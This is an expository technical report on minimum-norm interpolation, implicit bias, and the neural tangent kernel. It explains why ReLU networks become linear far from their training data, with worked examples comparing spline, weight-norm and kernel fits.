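# Minimum-norm interpolation and how ReLU networks extrapolate beyond their training data

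## What interpolation, extrapolation and implicit bias mean

Minimum-norm interpolation means choosing, from all the functions that fit a set of data exactly, the one with the smallest norm, a measure of a function's size. This matters for neural networks because a modern network usually has far more parameters (adjustable numbers) than training examples. Many settings of the parameters therefore fit the examples perfectly, and they can give very different outputs on new inputs. Training ends at one of these settings, and the network's outputs far from the data depend almost entirely on which one.

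Training here means gradient descent, which starts from some initial parameters and repeatedly moves them a small step in the direction that most reduces the loss. In this subject, the loss is nearly always the squared difference between the network's outputs and the correct labels, summed over the training examples.

The networks in question use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, the function max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, write a two-layer network, one with a single hidden layer, in essentially this form:

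f(x) = a₁·max(0, u₁·x + b₁) + … + aₘ·max(0, uₘ·x + bₘ) + c

Each term is a hidden unit. It outputs zero on one side of the boundary where uᵢ·x + bᵢ = 0 and rises linearly on the other, so its graph looks like a sheet of paper with one fold. The bias term bᵢ sets where the fold lies. Some theoretical work, such as *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (Lai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), leaves out the bias terms. Every fold then passes through the origin, doubling the input doubles the output, and the network is exactly linear along the whole of every ray from the origin. Proofs often bring the bias terms back by appending a constant 1 to every input.

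A network is overparameterised when it has more parameters than training examples. *Interpolation* means fitting every training example exactly, and a function that does so is an interpolant. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) proves that a two-layer ReLU network needs only 2n + d weights to fit any labels on n points in d dimensions. The paper also reports an experiment on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images. A network with about 1.65 million parameters, trained with no explicit penalty on its complexity, fitted the true labels perfectly and classified 85.75% of unseen test images correctly. When trained on the same images with random labels, the network again fitted every label, but its test accuracy fell to 9.78%, about the level of guessing. A perfect fit to the training set therefore does not by itself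 show how a network will behave on other inputs.

*Extrapolation* needs a definition of "elsewhere". Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, start from the support of the training distribution, D, which is the region the training inputs can come from. Let g be the true function, f the trained model, ℓ a loss, and P some distribution over inputs outside D. The extrapolation error of f is the average loss over P:

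extrapolation error = E[ℓ(f(x), g(x))], with x drawn from P

The extrapolation error depends on P. The same model can have a tiny error just outside D and an enormous one a thousand times further out, so the claim that a network "extrapolates well" is incomplete unless it specifies P.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) define the terms differently in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*. They call a prediction interpolation when the new input lies in the convex hull of the data (the smallest convex region containing all the points) and extrapolation when it lies outside. They argue that in more than about 100 dimensions new samples almost never fall inside the hull, so nearly every prediction is an extrapolation. The rest of this report uses the definition of Xu and colleagues, under which a prediction on a new photograph from the same source as the training set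 is not extrapolation.

### Two fits that agree on all the data

Suppose the training data are three examples with inputs −1, 0 and 1 and labels equal to the inputs. The network max(0, x) − max(0, −x) equals x, so it fits all three. Adding a hidden unit c·max(0, x − 2) keeps the fit exact for any value of c, because the unit outputs zero for every x up to 2. The two networks can differ only beyond x = 2. At x = 12 the first predicts 12 and the second predicts 12 + 10c, which can be any number depending on c. For example, it is 112 when c = 10 and 0 when c = −1.2.

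Gradient descent does not fix this, because it leaves the extra unit's parameters at their initial values. In the formula from Lai and colleagues, the gradient of a hidden unit's weights sums contributions only from the examples on which the unit is active, and the extra unit is active on none. The gradient of its output weight is also zero, because it is proportional to the unit's output, which is zero on all the data.

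*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) shows that, among all the parameter settings that minimise the training loss, some can give arbitrarily large predictions. This is true even for an architecture whose predictions stay bounded after ordinary training in the infinite-width limit. Any guarantee about distant inputs therefore has to take into account the initialisation and the path of training.

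### Implicit bias in linear regression

The *implicit bias* of a training algorithm is its tendency to reach some interpolants and not others, even though no term in the loss distinguishes between them. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, describes the ideal result as a function R of the parameters such that, whenever training reaches zero loss, it reaches the zero-loss solution with the smallest R. Theorists have such an R for linear regression, and the argument is short.

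The model predicts w·x, with no hidden layer. Suppose there is one training example, the input (1, 2) with label 5. A weight vector (w₁, w₂) fits it when

w₁ + 2w₂ = 5

which is the equation of a line, so there are infinitely many interpolants. The gradient of the squared error is 2(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5) times the vector (1, 2). Its length changes during training, but its direction is always that of the training input. Starting from (0, 0) with a step size of 0.05, gradient descent goes to (0.5, 1), then to (0.75, 1.5), halving the remaining error each time, and converges to (1, 2). At the new input (2, −1) this solution predicts 1·2 − 2·1 = 0.

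If the weights start at (2, −1) instead, the initial prediction on the training example is again 0, the steps are the same as before, and the weights converge to (3, 1). These weights also fit the example, since 3 + 2 = 5, but at the input (2, −1) they predict 3·2 − 1·1 = 5, whereas the earlier run predicted 0. The data and algorithm are the same in both runs, but the predictions differ because (2, −1) is perpendicular to the only training input. Gradient steps therefore never change the weights in that direction, and the final prediction at (2, −1) is the same as the one the starting weights gave.

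The same argument works with more examples, as *Direction Matters* (Wu, Braverman and colleagues, 2020) shows. Each example contributes a gradient that is a multiple of its own input, so every step lies in the span of the inputs, which is the set of all their weighted sums. Any interpolant w is the sum of a part inside the span and a part perpendicular to it. The data determine the inside part, so it is the same for every interpolant. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from the starting point w₀ to w is therefore a constant plus the squared distance between their perpendicular parts. Gradient descent never changes the perpendicular part, so the second term is zero and gradient descent reaches the interpolant closest to the start. If the start is zero, this is the interpolant of smallest Euclidean norm. In the example, (1, 2) has norm √5 and (3, 1) has norm √10. The argument requires only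 a step size at which training converges. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives the same argument for stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from part of the data.

In this model, a prediction is arbitrary only if the input lies outside the span of the training data, however near or far the input is. For example, (10, 20) is far from (1, 2), but every interpolant predicts 50 there because (10, 20) is a multiple of (1, 2).

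The norm depends on the algorithm. Vardi notes that mirror descent, a family of methods that measure step length differently, reaches the interpolant closest to the starting point under another notion of distance.

The minimum-norm answer is not always the right one. If the label 5 came from true weights (3, 1), the solution reached by starting from zero is wrong by 5 at (2, −1). *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* includes a related warning about reading too much into the norm. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the minimum-norm fit without preprocessing had a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. After a wavelet transform of the images, the norm rose to 390 and the error fell to 0.6%. The two norms refer to different features, though, so the result is mainly evidence against comparing norms across representations.

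None of this automatically applies to ReLU networks. Vardi reports that for a single ReLU neuron trained with squared loss, no non-trivial function R of the weights describes the solution that training reaches.

### Why a finite ReLU network ends in a straight line

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that any finite ReLU network, deep or shallow, follows a single linear formula (plus a constant) from some point onward along any ray from the origin. This holds however the network was trained.

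The inputs that switch on the same hidden units form a region where each ReLU acts as either the identity or zero, so the network there is a linear function plus a constant. Each region is an intersection of half-spaces and therefore convex, so it contains the whole segment between any two of its points, and a ray that leaves it cannot come back. N hidden units have at most 2ᴺ on-off patterns, so a ray changes region only finitely many times and eventually stays in one region.

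In a two-layer ReLU network, let hidden unit i have input weights uᵢ, bias bᵢ and output weight aᵢ. Along the ray x = tv, where v is a fixed direction and t grows from 0, the unit switches at most once, at t = −bᵢ/(uᵢ·v) if that number is positive. Beyond the last switch, the network's slope along the ray is constant and equals the sum of aᵢ(uᵢ·v) over the units with uᵢ·v > 0.

Fitting the data determines neither quantity. In the one-dimensional example above, the last switch to the right was at 2 and the final slope was 1 + c, with c arbitrary. Moving that switch from 2 to two million would not have changed the fit. The argument guarantees that linearity begins somewhere, but it doesn't establish where or with what slope. Xu and colleagues stress this gap when they distinguish their own theorem, which concerns the rate at which predictions become linear, from the counting of regions. The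 argument also relies on there being a last switch, but their theorem is about infinitely wide networks, which need not have one because they have infinitely many hidden units.

Even so, eventual linearity can make a classifier assign a probability near 1 to one class on inputs unlike anything in its training set. A classifier produces one output per class and turns the outputs into probabilities by comparing their exponentials. Far along a ray, the outputs are straight lines, usually with different slopes, so the gaps between them grow without limit and the probability of one class tends to 1. Hein and colleagues prove this for almost every direction, on the mild condition that no two classes have the same linear part in any region.

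### Two norms

Minimum-norm interpolation finds the function of least norm, within a chosen space, that takes the required values at the data points. The result depends on the choice of space and norm. Li, Shi and Zhou (2026) state the problem in this general form in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation in Weighted Variation Spaces*. In the norm they choose, a hidden unit that is active only on a small cap at the edge of the domain adds little to the total. For ReLU networks on the unit ball, they prove that the error of the minimum-norm interpolant shrinks at least as fast as h^(3/4), where h is the largest distance from any point of the ball to the nearest data point, provided the target function has finite norm. The theorem gives no bound outside the ball.

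Two norms recur in the theory of how ReLU networks extrapolate. The *function norm* applies to very wide networks and comes from the neural tangent kernel, which uses the network's gradients to measure similarity between inputs. Minimising this norm amounts to linear regression on an infinite list of features instead of the raw input. The *weight norm* is the Euclidean norm of the network's weights. *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) uses it to define a minimum-norm network of any depth. Savarese and colleagues leave the bias terms out of the weight norm, and note that including them would change their results substantially.

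The values that the weight norm assigns to functions do not match the norm of any kernel. A norm that comes from a kernel obeys the parallelogram law, under which the squared norms of f₁ + f₂ and f₁ − f₂ add up to twice the sum of the squared norms of f₁ and f₂. *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (2019) gives a counterexample. Two single ReLU units with different unit-length directions have a value of 1 each, while their sum and their difference have a value of 2 each. The squared values of the sum and difference therefore add up to 8, but the law requires 4.

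The two norms also give different predictions. *Gradient Dynamics of Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (Williams, Trager and colleagues, 2019) shows that for networks with one-dimensional input and infinitely many hidden units, the function norm becomes a weighted integral of the squared second derivative when only the output weights are trained. The fit is then a smooth cubic spline for suitable initial distributions of the units. The weight norm penalises the total unsquared change of slope, and joining neighbouring data points with straight lines minimises it.

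Take the inputs −1, 0 and 1 with labels 1, 0 and 1. Among functions that fit these points exactly, only |x| has the smallest possible total change of slope, which is 2. Minimising the integral of the squared second derivative instead, with equal weight everywhere and no penalty on straight lines, gives the natural cubic spline. A sharp corner would make this integral infinite, so the spline spreads its bend over the whole interval, and its total change of slope is 3. Both functions fit the data exactly and are straight lines beyond x = 1, but the spline has slope 1.5 there and |x| has slope 1. At x = 3, |x| predicts 3 and the spline predicts 4. At x = 101, |x| predicts 101 and the spline predicts 151.

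## How gradient descent on very wide networks selects a minimum-norm function

In linear regression, gradient descent reaches the interpolant closest to its starting point because every step lies in the span of the training inputs. The same argument covers a very wide ReLU network if we replace each input x with a much longer vector, the gradient of the network's output at x with respect to all the parameters. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, showed that in the limit of infinite width these vectors, or at least their inner products, stay constant during training. Training then amounts to linear regression on fixed features.

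### From parameter steps to output dynamics

Let f(x) be the output of a network with parameters θ, and let the loss be half the sum of (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² over n training examples. With infinitesimally small steps, gradient descent becomes *gradient flow*, in which the parameters move continuously:

dθ/dt = −Σⱼ (f(xⱼ) − yⱼ) ∇f(xⱼ)

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. By the chain rule, the output at any input x, in the training set or not, changes at the rate ∇f(x)·dθ/dt, so

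df(x)/dt = −Σⱼ Kₜ(x, xⱼ)(f(xⱼ) − yⱼ), where Kₜ(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′)

The function Kₜ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK) at time t. It measures how much a step that corrects the error at one input also moves the prediction at another. Let u be the vector of outputs on the training inputs, y the vector of labels and H(t) the n × n matrix with entries Kₜ(xᵢ, xⱼ). Then, as Xu and colleagues write it,

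du/dt = −H(t)(u − y)

This equation is exact at any width. It is hard to solve because H(t) depends on the parameters, which u alone does not determine.

### Why the kernel stays constant at infinite width

Bietti and Mairal (2019), in *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels*, work with a two-layer network of m hidden units without bias terms,

f(x) = √(2/m) · Σⱼ vⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x)

in which every weight starts as an independent standard normal number. The derivative with respect to vⱼ is √(2/m)·max(0, wⱼ·x). The derivative with respect to wⱼ is √(2/m)·vⱼx if the unit is active and zero otherwise. Write 1(·) for the function that equals 1 when a condition holds and 0 when it fails. The kernel is then

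Kₜ(x, x′) = (2/m) Σⱼ [max(0, wⱼ·x) max(0, wⱼ·x′) + vⱼ² (x·x′) 1(wⱼ·x ≥ 0) 1(wⱼ·x′ ≥ 0)]

This is an average over units, so by the law of large numbers its value at initialisation converges to a fixed value as m grows. Each derivative has a factor of 1/√m, so each weight moves by an amount of order 1/√m during training, and the average barely changes. The output still changes by a finite amount because each of the m units shifts its contribution by about 1/m, and these shifts add up.

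Jacot and colleagues prove that the kernel stays constant for networks of any depth, but their theorem sends the layer widths to infinity one after another and requires a twice-differentiable activation, which excludes the ReLU. They remark that this smoothness condition does not seem strictly necessary. Their result covers finite training times. According to *The asymptotic spectrum of the Hessian of DNN throughout training* (2019), Arora and co-workers extended it to unlimited time for squared loss.

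Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, compare the network with its linearisation, the model obtained by keeping only the first-order dependence on the parameters around their initial values. They show that, for inputs of length at most 1, the two predictions differ by at most a constant times 1/√m throughout training. A theory of extrapolation must also cover longer inputs, and Ziomek and colleagues explain that one can lift the length restriction without affecting the limit. For the network above, this is because multiplying the input by a positive number c multiplies the outputs of both the network and its linearisation by c, and so multiplies the gap between them by c. At any finite width, the absolute error therefore grows with distance from the origin along a ray, while the relative error stays the same.

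### Kernel regression as a minimum-norm problem

Once H is constant, the equation for the training outputs has the solution u(t) − y = e^(−Ht)(u(0) − y). Putting this into the equation for df(x)/dt and integrating over all time gives

f∞(x) = f₀(x) + k(x)·H⁻¹(y − u(0))

where f₀ is the function computed by the network before training and k(x) is the vector of kernel values K(x, x₁), …, K(x, xₙ). If f₀ is zero everywhere, what remains is the standard formula for kernel regression:

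f∞(x) = k(x)·H⁻¹y

The formula requires H to be invertible. Xu and colleagues note that this holds when no two training inputs are parallel, which a bias term guarantees for distinct inputs. Multiplying the kernel by a constant does not change the result, because the constant cancels between k(x) and H⁻¹.

Now let φ(x) be any list of features, possibly infinite, whose inner products reproduce the kernel: φ(x)·φ(x′) = K(x, x′). Xu and colleagues prove in their Lemma 2 that the kernel regression function equals φ(x)·β, where β solves the problem

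minimise ‖β‖ subject to φ(xᵢ)·β = yᵢ for every i

For the proof, let Φ be the matrix with rows φ(x₁), …, φ(xₙ), so that H = ΦΦᵀ, and put β* = ΦᵀH⁻¹y. This vector fits the data, since Φβ* = HH⁻¹y = y. It also gives the kernel regression function, since φ(x)·β* = k(x)·H⁻¹y. If another vector β fits the data too, then Φ(β − β*) = 0, and so

β*·(β − β*) = (H⁻¹y)·Φ(β − β*) = 0

By Pythagoras, ‖β‖² = ‖β*‖² + ‖β − β*‖², so every other solution is longer.

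The function norm of f is the length of the shortest β that produces f. For the trained network, the squared norm is y·H⁻¹y. Training reaches the minimum-norm solution because gradient steps only add multiples of the training features φ(xᵢ) to β.

### The features of a two-layer ReLU network

For the two-layer ReLU network, Xu and colleagues give the feature map explicitly in their Lemma 3. For every possible vector w of hidden weights, drawn from the standard normal distribution, φ(x) contains two entries, up to a constant factor:

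x·1(w·x ≥ 0) and (w·x)·1(w·x ≥ 0)

The entry on the left is itself a vector and comes from training the hidden weights. The entry on the right comes from training the output weights. A function in this space therefore has the form

f(x) = E[(b(w)·x + c(w)(w·x)) 1(w·x ≥ 0)]

where E is the average over w, and its squared norm is the smallest possible value of E[‖b(w)‖² + c(w)²]. The folds, where w·x = 0, stay where the random initialisation put them. Training chooses only the coefficients b and c, and it spreads them over all the folds in the way that keeps their mean square smallest.

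The inner product of two such feature vectors has a closed form. Let θ now stand for the angle between x and x′. A random w activates both inputs when it falls in the overlap of two half-spaces, which has probability (π − θ)/2π. The average of max(0, w·x) max(0, w·x′) is a standard integral, equal to |x||x′|(sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/2π. Doubling both terms and adding them gives

K(x, x′) = 2 x·x′ (1 − θ/π) + |x||x′| sin θ/π

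which agrees with the formula of Bietti and Mairal. The kernel equals 2|x|² when the inputs coincide, |x||x′|/π when they are perpendicular, and 0 when they point in opposite directions.

Without biases, this space leaves out many functions. Since max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z, the difference f(x) − f(−x) is linear in x for every two-layer ReLU network without biases, whatever its weights. Bietti and Mairal find the corresponding gap in the kernel on the unit sphere, where its eigenvalues are zero for every odd degree from 3 upwards. They note that adding a bias can remove the gap.

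To include bias terms, replace x by (x, 1) in the formula. For a one-dimensional input, the angle between (x, 1) and (x′, 1) is |arctan x − arctan x′|, and the product of their lengths with the sine of that angle is |x − x′|. The kernel becomes

K(x, x′) = 2(1 + xx′)(1 − |arctan x − arctan x′|/π) + |x − x′|/π

This version assumes that the bias terms start as random numbers, like the other weights. *On the Similarity between the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels* (2020) shows that if the biases start at zero and are then trained, the kernel instead equals the bias-free kernel plus a term that depends on the inputs' directions but not their lengths.

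The kernel also gives the origin a special role. Kim (2025) points out in *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel* that rotating all the inputs leaves the feature geometry unchanged, but shifting them changes it. In one dimension, for example, K(0, 0) = 2 but K(1, 1) = 4. Two datasets that differ only by a shift can therefore lead to different extrapolations.

### An example, and the effect of which layers train

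Take again the inputs −1, 0 and 1 with labels 1, 0 and 1. The one-dimensional formula gives

- K(−1, −1) = K(1, 1) = 4 and K(0, 0) = 2
- K(−1, 0) = K(0, 1) ≈ 1.818
- K(−1, 1) ≈ 0.637

Solving for H⁻¹y gives the coefficients 0.752, −1.367 and 0.752, so a network that starts at zero output learns

f(x) = 0.752 K(x, −1) − 1.367 K(x, 0) + 0.752 K(x, 1)

At x = 3 this function equals 2.55, compared with 3 for |x| and 4 for the natural cubic spline. The learned function has a corner at each data point because K(x, x′), as a function of x, has a corner at x′. Bietti and Mairal attribute this roughness to the gradients of the hidden weights.

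If only the output weights train, the kernel loses the contribution of the hidden weights and becomes

(1 + xx′)(1 − |arctan x − arctan x′|/π) + |x − x′|/π

The corners in its two terms cancel, so the fit is smooth, and it predicts 3.64 at x = 3. Both cases use the same architecture, data and distribution of initial weights.

This difference matters in practice because the way a programmer writes down the network can decide which layers train. Bietti and Mairal's formula places the factor 1/√m outside the weights, which is called the *NTK parametrisation*. The standard parametrisation omits this factor and makes the initial output weights smaller instead. According to the survey *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022), the initial kernel under the standard parametrisation grows without limit as the network widens, so the learning rate has to shrink. Jin and Montúfar (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient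 Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression*, prove that if all parameters share one learning rate, the movement of the hidden weights then becomes negligible and the network behaves as if only its output weights were training. According to Lee and colleagues, the two parametrisations train identically if each layer's learning rate is scaled correctly with width.

Jin and Montúfar also work out the weight in the curvature integral that Williams and colleagues derived for one-dimensional inputs. After a linear adjustment of the labels, training minimises the integral of g″(x)²/ζ(x), where g is the change from the initial function to the trained one and ζ(x) comes from the initial distribution of the folds. With standard normal weights and biases, ζ(x) is proportional to 1/(1 + x²)², so curvature is penalised least near the origin. A uniform distribution over a wide enough interval makes ζ constant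 and gives the natural cubic spline. Their one-dimensional theorem covers only the interval between the smallest and largest training inputs, so it doesn't by itself guarantee anything about extrapolation. The version for multidimensional inputs covers any bounded region.

### The part played by the initial function

A network with random weights does not usually start at zero output. Rearranging the general formula separates two contributions:

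f∞(x) = k(x)·H⁻¹y + [f₀(x) − k(x)·H⁻¹u(0)]

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks*, interpret the bracket as what is left of the initial function f₀ after subtracting the minimum-norm fit to its values on the training inputs. This remainder is zero on the training inputs, so it does not affect the training loss, but it is generally nonzero elsewhere. Training adds a minimum-norm correction to f₀ and leaves the remainder unchanged.

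Widening the network does not remove this part. In the infinite-width limit, f₀ is a random function with normally distributed values. For the bias-free network above, its value at x has mean zero and standard deviation |x|. Lee and colleagues derive the mean and variance of the trained network's prediction from the same facts. For the three-point example with both layers training, their formula gives a mean of 2.55 at x = 3 and a standard deviation of about 1.04. Two networks that were trained the same way and fit the data exactly might therefore predict 1.5 and 3.6 there. Without bias terms, this spread is exactly proportional to the distance from the origin along a ray.

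Averaged over random initialisations, the trained network is the minimum-norm fit, because f₀ averages to zero. Theorems about kernel regression, including the bounds of Ziomek and colleagues, apply to this average or to a network that starts at zero. Zhang and colleagues prove that a random initial function adds a non-negative term to the expected squared error. To avoid this, they propose training the difference between two copies of the network that start with identical weights, so that the initial output is exactly zero. The difference is rescaled to keep the kernel the same.

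The average prediction is also the posterior mean of a Gaussian process, a Bayesian model of random functions, with K as its covariance. The spread between trained networks can be treated as Bayesian uncertainty when only the output layer trains, but Lee and colleagues show that this is generally wrong when all layers train.

### Conditions of the kernel regime

Xu and colleagues define the kernel regime by infinite width, suitably scaled random initialisation, and infinitesimal gradient descent steps. The minimum-norm result also requires squared loss and training to convergence.

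The step size matters least because, with a fixed kernel, as in linear regression, any step size at which training converges leads to the same function. For finite wide networks, Lee and colleagues prove their result for learning rates below 2/(λmin + λmax), where λmin and λmax are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the limiting H.

Zhang and colleagues show that in this regime gradient flow reaches the same function as with squared loss for a broad class of regression losses, such as the p-th power of the absolute error for any p > 1. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, is not in this class. No finite weights minimise it, so the weights keep growing and eventually leave the region where the linearisation is accurate.

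Stopping training early changes which function the network learns. The error along each eigenvector of H shrinks like e^(−λt), where λ is the eigenvalue, up to a constant in the exponent that depends on how the loss is scaled. For 512 handwritten digits, Jacot and colleagues found that the two largest eigenvalues were 0.0457 and 0.00108, so the second component takes about 42 times as long to fit as the first. Many other components have even smaller eigenvalues and take longer still. A network stopped before convergence has not interpolated the data. Jin and Montúfar show that it approximates a smoothing spline, which gives up some accuracy on the data for lower curvature.

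The scaling of the output matters more than the width. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, call training *lazy* when the model stays close to its linearisation. For squared loss they show that this happens when

‖h(w₀) − y‖ · ‖D²h(w₀)‖ / ‖Dh(w₀)‖²

is much smaller than 1. Here h(w₀) is the model's initial output, and Dh and D²h are its first and second derivatives with respect to the parameters. If the initial output is zero, multiplying the model by a factor α divides this ratio by α. Even a narrow network can therefore train lazily. Conversely, a two-layer network with a factor of 1/m in front, instead of 1/√m, can keep changing its features however wide it is.

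### What fails when the features change

When the features change, the equation df(x)/dt = −Σⱼ Kₜ(x, xⱼ)(f(xⱼ) − yⱼ) remains exact, but Kₜ changes during training, so early and late steps lie in the spans of different features. The proof that the result has minimum norm then fails, because there is no single space in which to apply Pythagoras. Training may still tend towards simple functions, but the function norm of the initial kernel can no longer be used to identify which interpolant the network reaches.

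Chizat and colleagues showed this difference in an experiment. They generated labels with a network of three hidden units and trained a larger two-layer ReLU network on them. When the initial weights were small, the larger network's hidden units turned towards the directions of the three units that generated the labels. When the initial weights were large, the hidden units hardly moved, but the training loss still came close to zero. In a version with 100-dimensional inputs, test performance worsened as the initial weights grew, until it levelled off at that of the linearised model.

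Real networks lie somewhere between these cases. Jacot and colleagues trained four-layer ReLU networks for 200 steps and saw the kernel grow noticeably at width 500 but stay almost fixed at width 10,000. Lee and colleagues found close agreement between trained networks and their linearisations, including an image classifier with 1,024 channels per layer, and suggested that a surprising number of realistic networks may behave this way. Chizat and colleagues concluded the opposite after finding that standard convolutional image classifiers performed worse when forced to train lazily.

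The two findings are compatible. Lee and colleagues chose wide networks and small learning rates, so their results show that the theory describes networks built to meet its conditions. The drop in performance found by Chizat and colleagues is better evidence about ordinary practice, and it suggests that successful image classifiers depend on features that change during training. Lee and colleagues' results are also weaker evidence about extrapolation, because they compared predictions on test images from the same source as the training set and on points between two training images, where the data constrain the network far more than they do far from the training set.

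## Why predictions become linear along each direction

In the three-point example, the function that a very wide network learns from a zero starting output has a simple formula beyond the data. For x ≥ 1 it is

f(x) = 0.795x + 0.137 + 0.087·arctan(1/x)

The last term never exceeds 0.07 and shrinks towards zero, so the graph is almost a straight line immediately beyond the training data. Its slope is 0.752 at x = 1, 0.786 at x = 3 and 0.794 at x = 10.

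Xu and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that something like this happens for every training set and in every direction. The theorem concerns a two-layer ReLU network trained with squared loss in the kernel regime. For any direction v there is a number a(v), which depends on v and the training data, such that for every h > 0

[f((t + h)v) − f(tv)]/h → a(v) as t → ∞

The left side is the average slope over a stretch of length h that starts at distance t. This average is within ε of a(v) once t exceeds a constant multiple of 1/ε, so the error shrinks at least as fast as 1/t. Like other results about kernel regression, this result leaves out the contribution of a random initial function.

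### Few hidden units switch far from the origin

Without bias terms, f(tv) = t·f(v) for every t > 0, whatever the weights, so predictions are already linear along each direction from the origin. A network with bias terms in its hidden layer is a bias-free network applied to the longer vector x̂ = (x, 1). At x = tv, this vector is (tv, 1), and its direction approaches that of (v, 0) as t grows. If v has length 1, the angle between them is arctan(1/t), which is 5.7 degrees at t = 10 and 0.57 degrees at t = 100.

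The proof follows what this small rotation does to the hidden units. Let w be a unit's initial weights with its bias as the last entry, so that the unit is active when w·x̂ ≥ 0. The two kinds of feature from the previous section combine into one formula,

f(x) = E[q(w)·x̂ · 1(w·x̂ ≥ 0)]

where the vector q(w) collects the trained coefficients. The average slope between t and t + h then splits into two terms.

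The first term comes from the units active at tv. Each contributes q(w)·(v, 0), and if the set of active units never changed, this term would be the whole slope. At infinity the active units are those with w·(v, 0) ≥ 0. The units active at tv differ from these only for w in a thin wedge between two half-spaces, which contains a fraction arctan(1/t)/π of all units, or about 3.2% at t = 10. The first term is therefore within a constant times 1/t of its limit, a(v).

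The second term comes from the units that switch on or off between t and t + h. They make up roughly a fraction h/(πt(t + h)) of all units. Each changes the output by up to a constant times t + h, because the input has length t + h. Multiplying this change by the fraction of units and dividing by h again gives a constant times 1/t.

Both bounds hold only if the coefficients are not concentrated in the wedge. The minimum-norm solution meets this condition because gradient descent builds it from the features of finitely many training inputs, so q(w) can grow with the length of w but cannot spike in any particular direction.

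### A shorter derivation with a faster rate

The following derivation is new here and does not come from the cited papers. It starts from the kernel formula f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢK(x̂, x̂ᵢ), where K is the bias-free kernel applied to the longer vectors and the coefficients αᵢ are the entries of H⁻¹y. Multiplying one argument of this kernel by a positive number multiplies its value by the same number. Since (tv, 1) = t·(v, 1/t),

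f(tv) = t·F(1/t), where F(s) = Σᵢ αᵢK((v, s), (xᵢ, 1))

The kernel is smooth except where its two arguments are parallel. The vector (v, 0) is never parallel to a training vector (xᵢ, 1), because its last entry is 0 and theirs is 1. So F is smooth near s = 0 and has a Taylor expansion F(s) = a + bs + cs² + …, which gives

f(tv) = at + b + c/t + O(1/t²)

The slope at distance t is therefore a − c/t² plus smaller terms. It converges to a at the rate 1/t², faster than the theorem's 1/t, so it is within ε of a at a distance of about 1/√ε. In the three-point example, a = 0.795, b = 0.137 and c = 0.087.

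The two results are consistent because the theorem gives only an upper bound. Xu and colleagues bound the two error terms separately. If the wedge changes the first term by D/t to leading order, the switching units change the second by −D/t. The two errors then cancel, leaving a remainder of order 1/t².

A single network with a random starting function becomes linear a little more slowly. About 1/(πt) of the units switch beyond t, and their weights along v are only of order 1/t. Their contribution to the slope therefore has variance of order 1/t³ and typical size of order 1/t^1.5.

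Theorem 1 covers only two-layer networks, although the paper that proves it suggests the technique may extend to deeper ones. The shorter derivation does extend to deeper networks if the biases enter through a constant 1 appended to the input. *On the Similarity between the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels* proves that the bias-free ReLU kernel scales in the required way at any depth.

If the biases instead start at zero and then train, the term they add to the kernel does not depend on the inputs' lengths, as the previous section noted. So f(tv) = At + B for every t > 0, and the minimum-norm function is straight along the whole ray, not just far out. In the kernel regime, such a network cannot fit the labels 1, 4 and 9 at the inputs 1, 2 and 3, because all its folds start at the origin and training hardly moves them.

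### What the architecture fixes and what the norm fixes

Part of this behaviour does not depend on training. As the first section explained, Hein and colleagues show that any finite ReLU network becomes linear far enough along every ray. Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020), in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, prove a similar statement by induction over the layers. For a ReLU network of any fixed depth and width, the output along a direction u approaches a straight line whose slope and intercept depend only on u. With tanh activations, which level off at both ends, the output approaches a constant instead. Both statements hold for all weights, including random ones.

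The architecture leaves the slope open. In the three-point example it allows any slope to the right of the data, and the choice of norm or training method decides between them:

| How the fit is chosen | Final slope to the right |
|---|---|
| Smallest total change of slope | 1 |
| Natural cubic spline | 1.5 |
| Smallest function norm, both layers trained | 0.795 |
| Smallest function norm, only output weights trained | 1.289 |

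At x = 101 the first of these predicts 101 and the third predicts about 80.4. All four fit the same three points exactly.

The architecture also gives little information about where the straight part begins. If the weights and biases start as standard normal numbers, a fraction arctan(1/t)/π of the units switch beyond distance t along any ray. In a network with 1,000 hidden units, about one unit switches beyond t = 318, and with a million units that distance is about 318,000. The guarantee from counting regions therefore gets weaker as the network gets wider, and it disappears at infinite width. The kernel result doesn't weaken in this way, because it depends on how much the remaining units can change the slope, not on whether any remain.

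These distant folds have little effect because they are rare and shallow. For standard normal initialisation, Jin and Montúfar's curvature penalty penalises bending the function at x = 10 about 10,000 times as heavily as bending it by the same amount at the origin. That penalty applies only within the range of the data, but the same scarcity of folds continues beyond it.

The learned function still bends slightly beyond the last data point. A unit that folds at x = 2 and is active to the left of its fold is active on all three training inputs, so it is linear across them. Gradient descent adjusts this unit to fit the data, which also changes how much the function bends at x = 2. By contrast, the unit max(0, x − 2) in the first section was inactive on all the data, so it received no gradient.

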